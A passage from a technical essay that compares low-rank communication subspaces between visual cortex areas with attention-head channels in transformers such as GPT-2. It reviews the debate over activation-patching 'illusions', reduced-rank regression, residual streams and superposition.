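| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
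| The same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden activity | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part unread by the mover heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole stream vector at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the null part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching all of the MLP's activity had no such effect. The stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues consider the stream less vulnerable to the problem because every earlier component's contribution to that token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. They also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A search that optimises for the output can therefore find an effective direction even if the layer has learned nothing about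 the task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. A network's activity naturally varies in directions that don't affect later layers, so they expect even a faithful direction to have a null part. In the small network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has one because it isn't fully aligned with the output weights, (0, 2, 1). Removing the null part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal.

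The result depends on whether we rescale the remaining vector to length 1, as the table shows.

| Direction | Output after the full patch | Null part removed, not rescaled | Null part removed, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0), which doesn't | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the test identifies the direction that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles. They argue that it isn't artificial in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components.

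Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch changed only 4.2 per cent of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant direction. A patch can greatly reduce the logit difference without changing the prediction. For example, lowering the probability of one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the difference, but that name is still the more likely one. Makelov and colleagues counter that several components usually share a task, so one that halves the difference matters even if it can't change the prediction alone.

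The two groups also disagree about factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that change a fact the model recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The effect disappears when the null part of the direction is removed. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it probably wouldn't work for other pairs. This is a fair criticism of the directions as explanations of how the model stores facts, but it also confirms that a successful patch can be uninformative.

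Both groups agree about the residual stream in the task with two names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search there and found a direction that changed about 70 per cent of predictions, close to the 74.8 per cent in the original experiment.

Merullo and colleagues knew of the problem and tested their inhibition channels with the same two measures. Patching the channels reduced the logit difference by 97.5 per cent and changed 35 per cent of predictions. Their baseline, patching all of the MLP's activity, scored −8 and 0 per cent, but it is easy to beat because the MLP contributes little to the task. A more demanding comparison is the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues derived from the mover heads' attention, which scored 111.5 and 45.1 per cent.

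Even a large effect can come through a path that is normally inactive, as the MLP direction shows. Better evidence for the inhibition channels is that Merullo and colleagues took the directions from the heads' weights instead of searching for directions that changed the output. The composition scores indicate that the mover head reads those directions, and removing the matching parts weakened the model's normal behaviour.

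Wu and colleagues' results suggest that none of these channels is enough alone. They searched the activity of each layer 8 head for a direction that carries the position signal. Patching this direction in one head at a time changed no predictions, and patching it in the two most important heads together changed less than 20 per cent of them.

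## Cortical and transformer subspaces compared

An attention head and a communication subspace between V1 and V2 have the same mathematical form. We can write both as two steps:

V1 to V2: predicted V2 activity = (xU)Vᵀ

One attention head: output for one attended token = (xW_V)W_Oᵀ

Here x is a row of numbers, either the activity of the V1 neurons or the stream vector of the attended token. In both cases, changing x has no effect on the output if the result in brackets stays the same.

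The formula is exact for the attention head, apart from layer normalization, but only approximate for the cortex. However, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) describes linear readout as a dominant hypothesis about how brain areas extract information from each other.

A head's attention weight scales its output, so the subspace stays fixed while its gain changes with the text. Similarly, in the regression by Celotto and colleagues, pupil size and running speed scale the link between two patterns.

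### Where the limit on dimensions comes from

The 64-dimension limit on each head in GPT-2 small is a design choice, and *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models with heads 128, 256 and 512 dimensions wide. The estimate of about two dimensions between V1 and V2 comes from recordings, and it rose as Semedo included more trials. The synaptic connections between the two areas could have a much higher rank.

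In *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks*, Clark and Beiran (2024) distinguish two ways in which the brain could limit the rank. An anatomical bottleneck is a set of intermediate neurons that collect activity from the source and broadcast it to the target. In an effective bottleneck, the source projects directly to the target with connection strengths that follow a low-rank pattern. For example, if every connection has the same strength, the target responds only to the source's average activity.

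The width of a head is like an anatomical bottleneck, since everything the head moves must pass through 64 numbers. The channels of one or two dimensions that Merullo and colleagues found between heads are more like an effective bottleneck, because they come from the trained weights rather than the architecture. The learned channels are therefore the better match for V1 and V2, which also connect directly.

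Learning could produce low-dimensional subspaces in both cortex and transformers because the receiving component may need only a few dimensions of the sender's activity. Clark and Beiran point out that a region that needs a one-dimensional signal from another needs only a rank-1 connection. Hebbian plasticity, which changes a synapse according to the product of the activity on its two sides, could create such a connection. Choosing between two names in GPT-2 small also requires only one dimension. But nobody has shown that V2 needs only two dimensions of V1 activity for what it does.

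### One shared stream and many separate projections

All the components of a standard transformer write to the same residual stream, while each cortical area has its own neurons and sends separate axons to its targets. If two attention heads add 3 and −3 along the same direction of the stream, a later head that reads this direction gets 0 and can't recover either contribution. A V2 neuron that receives 3 and −3 from two cortical areas can weight the first by 1 and the second by 0.5, for a total of 1.5, and another V2 neuron can weight them differently.

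Stream directions are therefore a shared resource. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* uses the term "clean-up behaviour" for components that clear a direction by writing the negative of what it holds, so the model can reuse the direction for different information.

Some recent models no longer have a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model with "hyper-connections", which keep several parallel streams and update them at each layer:

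X_new = BX + C F(AX)

X holds one stream per row. A combines the streams into the input of the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with each other. The rows and columns of B each sum to 1, which keeps training stable. With two streams, B could replace both with their average, erasing any difference between them. Information can therefore disappear from such a model without any component writing its negative.

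Another design, Attention Residuals, replaces the fixed sum with a weighted combination of earlier outputs. Each layer's learned weights determine how much of each earlier output it receives (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). A layer can then respond differently to the same direction depending on which layer wrote it, much as a V2 neuron can respond differently to inputs from different areas.

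### What counts as private in a transformer

In a transformer, the closest counterpart of private V1 activity is the hidden activity of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, at least three quarters of the dimensions of this activity have no effect on the MLP's output.

Private activity in V1 can drive further local activity and later become predictive of downstream activity, because V1 neurons connect to each other. An MLP's hidden neurons lack these connections, and their activity isn't used again after the MLP writes its output.

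Attention heads retain some internal activity for longer. A head's keys and values for one token remain available when the model processes later tokens. Other heads generally can't read them, but in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, groups of four heads share keys and values (Li, Han et al., 2026, *Transformer Connectomics*).

A residual stream direction that one head ignores is a weaker counterpart, because every later component can still read it. GPT-2 small uses information that persists in the stream this way. Wang found that MLP neurons read the token embeddings more strongly in later layers. The share of pairs coupled above chance exceeded the share below chance by 8 percentage points in layer 0 and by 88 in layer 11. The heads in layer 0 couple weakly to those in layers 1 to 7 but strongly to those in layers 10 and 11, so some of what they write seems to be used by the last layers. A cortical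 signal, by contrast, fades unless neurons keep it active, and it reaches a distant area only through a direct projection or a relay.

### One-way layers and feedback

Within one pass through a standard transformer, a head in layer 8 can't affect a head in layer 3. It can do so only through the token the model chooses, which the model then processes from the first layer. With 50,257 possible tokens, each choice carries at most about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,257). V1 and V2, by contrast, send signals to each other continuously.

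One objection to the cortical regressions doesn't apply to transformers, because their layers run in a fixed order and activity in a later head can't have caused activity in an earlier one. Common input is still a problem because heads in the same layer read the same residual stream. Li and colleagues report that this shared input raises the correlations between these heads by orders of magnitude.

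Looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once, come closer to feedback. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) combines such loops with parallel streams that the model updates after each round. A later layer's output in one round can then affect an earlier layer in the next. The layers still run one after another, whereas V1 and V2 are active at the same time.

### Weights and activity

A composition score measures the communication that the weights allow, whereas reduced-rank regression also depends on how much activity varies along each dimension. In the regression, a small weight on a highly variable dimension can therefore count for more than a large weight on a less variable one.

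Suppose a head can write equally strongly along two directions, but on real text it uses only the first. One later head reads only the first direction, and another reads only the second. Both links have a composition score of √0.5, or 0.71, although the second never carries a signal. A regression would find the first link and miss the second. If an unusual text activated the second direction, the composition score would be the better guide. The same ambiguity affects private dimensions in the cortex.

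Li and colleagues compared weights and activity across all pairs of heads in different layers. For the weights, they used a version of the composition score that isn't divided by the sizes of the matrices. For the activity, they measured the length of each head's output vector at every token, removed the part that varied with the length of the stream vector, and correlated what remained between heads.

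| Model | Correlation between weight and activity measures, all pairs | Highest value reported within a third of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.20 (middle and late) |
| Pythia-160m | 0.00 | 0.40 (early) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.17 (early) |

Strong links in the weights thus poorly predict which heads are active together across the whole model. Karimi and Orlandi found a similar mismatch in mice between anatomical connections and the strength of prediction. But an output's length does not indicate its direction, so two heads could exchange a signal along one direction without their output lengths being correlated. Removing the effect of the stream's length also leaves most of the common input in place, because the heads also read the stream's direction. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the channels in the weights are unused.

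When Li and colleagues grouped GPT-2 small's heads using only the activity measure, the groups partly matched the heads' known roles in the circuit for the two-name task. The agreement was 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles.

### Applying the cortical method to successive layers

A transformer's skip connection carries the stream forward unchanged while components add to it. If we treated the stream before a layer as V1 and the stream after it as V2, a reduced-rank regression from one to the other would therefore give a high rank, even if the layer's only head passed on a single dimension.

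Suppose a layer has one head, which attends only to the current token, reads the direction r and writes along w. The new stream vector is

x_new = x + (xr)wᵀ = x(I + rwᵀ)

The head's own map, rwᵀ, has rank 1, but the regression estimates I + rwᵀ, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection. In GPT-2 small, this matrix has rank 768, or 767 if the head exactly erases the direction it reads, so at most one dimension would appear private.

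The result depends on the choice of source and target. For example, a stream might have three dimensions that vary independently, with a head that takes half of x1 and adds it to x3.

| Source | Target | Rank found | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | Stream after the layer | 3 | The skip connection copies every dimension |
| Stream before the layer | The head's output | 1 | The head reads only x1 |
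| Stream before the layer | Output of a head that attends to an unrelated earlier token | 0 | The source doesn't include that token |
| The head's output | Output of another head in the same layer that also reads x1 | 1 | Both heads have the same input |

The third row matters because attention heads mainly move information between tokens, and a regression that uses only the current token would treat much of that information as noise. The fourth row is another case of the common-input problem, since neither head receives the other's output.

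Capping the rank wouldn't help, because when the source predicts the target perfectly, the second step of reduced-rank regression amounts to principal component analysis of the target. The method would return the dimensions along which the later stream varies most, which may be unrelated to what the head reads.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to this in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They used an unrestricted linear map to predict the stream after each layer from the stream before it. They centred both sets of vectors, scaled them to the same total size, and defined the linearity score as one minus the squared error, which is the R² of a regression tested on the data used to fit it. The score was close to 1 in every model, and they give it as about 0.99 in their summary.

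Most of this score comes from the skip connection, since a layer that did nothing would score exactly 1. When Razzhigaev and colleagues isolated what the layer had added by subtracting the earlier stream from the later one, the score fell considerably. They also found that each layer adds little compared with the size of the stream. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports the same for OPT-175B, where the stream vectors before and after most layers have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

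Neither study capped the rank, but a cap would probably have to be high. When Wang and colleagues applied their restoration test to the residual stream, they needed 96.9 per cent of the dimensions to recover more than 99 per cent of the lost performance.

A fair test has to compare the outputs of components. One could record an earlier head's outputs on ordinary text as a matrix H, with one row per token, and multiply it by a later head's value matrix:

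Z = HW_V

Z is the earlier head's contribution to the later head's values, if we fold the fixed parts of layer normalization into W_V and divide each row of H by the recorded σ. Principal component analysis of Z shows how many dimensions carry most of this contribution. The procedure follows reduced-rank regression but uses the model's actual weights instead of estimated ones, so common input can't create a false link. Unlike a composition score, it also weights each dimension by its variance.

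The test would need a baseline, as Semedo's did. If capturing 95 per cent of the variance took 40 dimensions for the earlier head's output but only 2 for Z, the channel would be narrow relative to that output. If both took 2, the low number would only show that the earlier head's output is itself low-dimensional. Deleting Z's dimensions would then show whether the model relies on them. No published study appears to have made this comparison in a transformer.

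### Few dimensions can carry many messages

The number of dimensions in a channel is not the number of different messages it can carry. If messages are rarely active at the same time, they can share dimensions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. For example, three messages can use three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each reader projects the combined vector onto its own direction and treats negative results as zero, roughly as an MLP neuron does.

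| Active messages | Combined vector | Reading for a | Reading for b | Reading for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one message is sent alone, its reader gets the full signal. When two are sent at once, they interfere and each reader gets only half the signal. When three are sent at once, they cancel completely. A regression would give a rank of 2 no matter how many messages shared the plane.

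Messages interfere less in a wider space. Wang notes that the stream can hold far more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. If 100 other messages of equal strength are active along random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, their combined interference is typically √(100/768), or 0.36 of the signal. In a channel with ten dimensions, one such message causes interference of about 0.32.

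Narrow channels are therefore most useful for messages that exclude one another. This fits the list-recall task, where the inhibition head has to indicate only one position at a time. A three-dimensional subspace distinguished about nine positions in that task before the regions began to fragment. Similarly, copying may involve more than two signals even though deleting two dimensions stops most of it.

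In the cortex, too, two predictive dimensions could carry two graded quantities or a larger set of patterns that V1 rarely produces together. The rank can't distinguish these cases. Even a single dimension can convey many values if they differ by more than the noise.

### Published comparisons and multi-area models

Li and colleagues make the most explicit comparison between brain networks and attention heads. They compare each head to a cortical region, and the residual stream and head composition together to white matter, the axon bundles that connect regions. They describe the analogy as purely methodological and don't claim that transformers work like the brain. Their analysis doesn't measure communication subspaces, because it reduces each head's activity to one number.

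*Communication Subspaces Align with Training in ANNs* applies the cortical idea directly to ResNet-50, an image-recognition network without attention heads. The study measures the angles between the network's activity and its weights, which were more closely aligned after training than before, although less so in deeper layers. Pairs of weight layers also became more aligned, whether they were linked directly, by a branch or by a skip connection. This suggests that training can match what one layer sends to what another receives, but the angles don't measure how many dimensions pass between them.

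Other comparisons concern the residual stream. The blog post *Serendipitous connections* uses the account by Elhage and colleagues to interpret the ventral stream, the visual pathway that supports object recognition, as a residual stream. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treat a transformer's residual stream as a dynamical system that evolves across layers, as neuroscientists do with neural population activity over time. Neither comparison is about low-rank channels between components.

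Researchers have also used the cortical method with a transformer as the source and a human brain as the target. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) uses a ridge version of reduced-rank regression to map a language model's vectors to the brain activity of people listening to speech. Nothing passes between the model and the listener, and they share only the language, so the study illustrates that a low-rank prediction can arise without communication.

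None of these works directly compares V1–V2 communication subspaces with the read and write subspaces of attention heads. The comparison here is based on the subspaces' shared mathematical form, not on evidence that the two systems developed it for the same reason or use it in the same way.

Models of several brain areas fall between transformers and cortex, because their connections are known but they also have feedback and local activity. Clark and Beiran simulated regions with random internal connections and rank-1 connections between regions. The random connections generate complex activity, but its overlap with the pattern that another region reads is only about 1/√N, where N is the number of neurons in the region. With 10,000 neurons, the overlap is about 0.01, so most of this activity stays within the region. If the connections between regions also have a random part, the complex activity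 spreads. Strong local activity can also prevent a region from passing on signals it receives.

Their analysis tracks the current each region sends to each of the others, which is the counterpart of comparing component outputs in a transformer. They note that an existing technique does something similar with recordings, by training a recurrent network to reproduce the recorded activity and then splitting each region's input into currents from the other regions.

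Barbosa and Ostojic (2022) modeled the auditory and prefrontal cortex in *Flexible inter-areal computations through low-rank communication subspaces*. The prefrontal network sends the current context to the auditory network, which uses it to compute a decision and sends that back through an orthogonal subspace. Information about the sound itself stays in the auditory network. A standard transformer would need separate layers for this exchange, since information can't return to an earlier layer within a forward pass.

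*Cognitive network interactions through communication subspaces* extends the approach to a model of the whole neocortex and reproduces the opposed activity of two large brain networks. The researchers built low-rank connections between areas into all three models, so the models show what such connections could do in a brain, but not whether the cortex has them.
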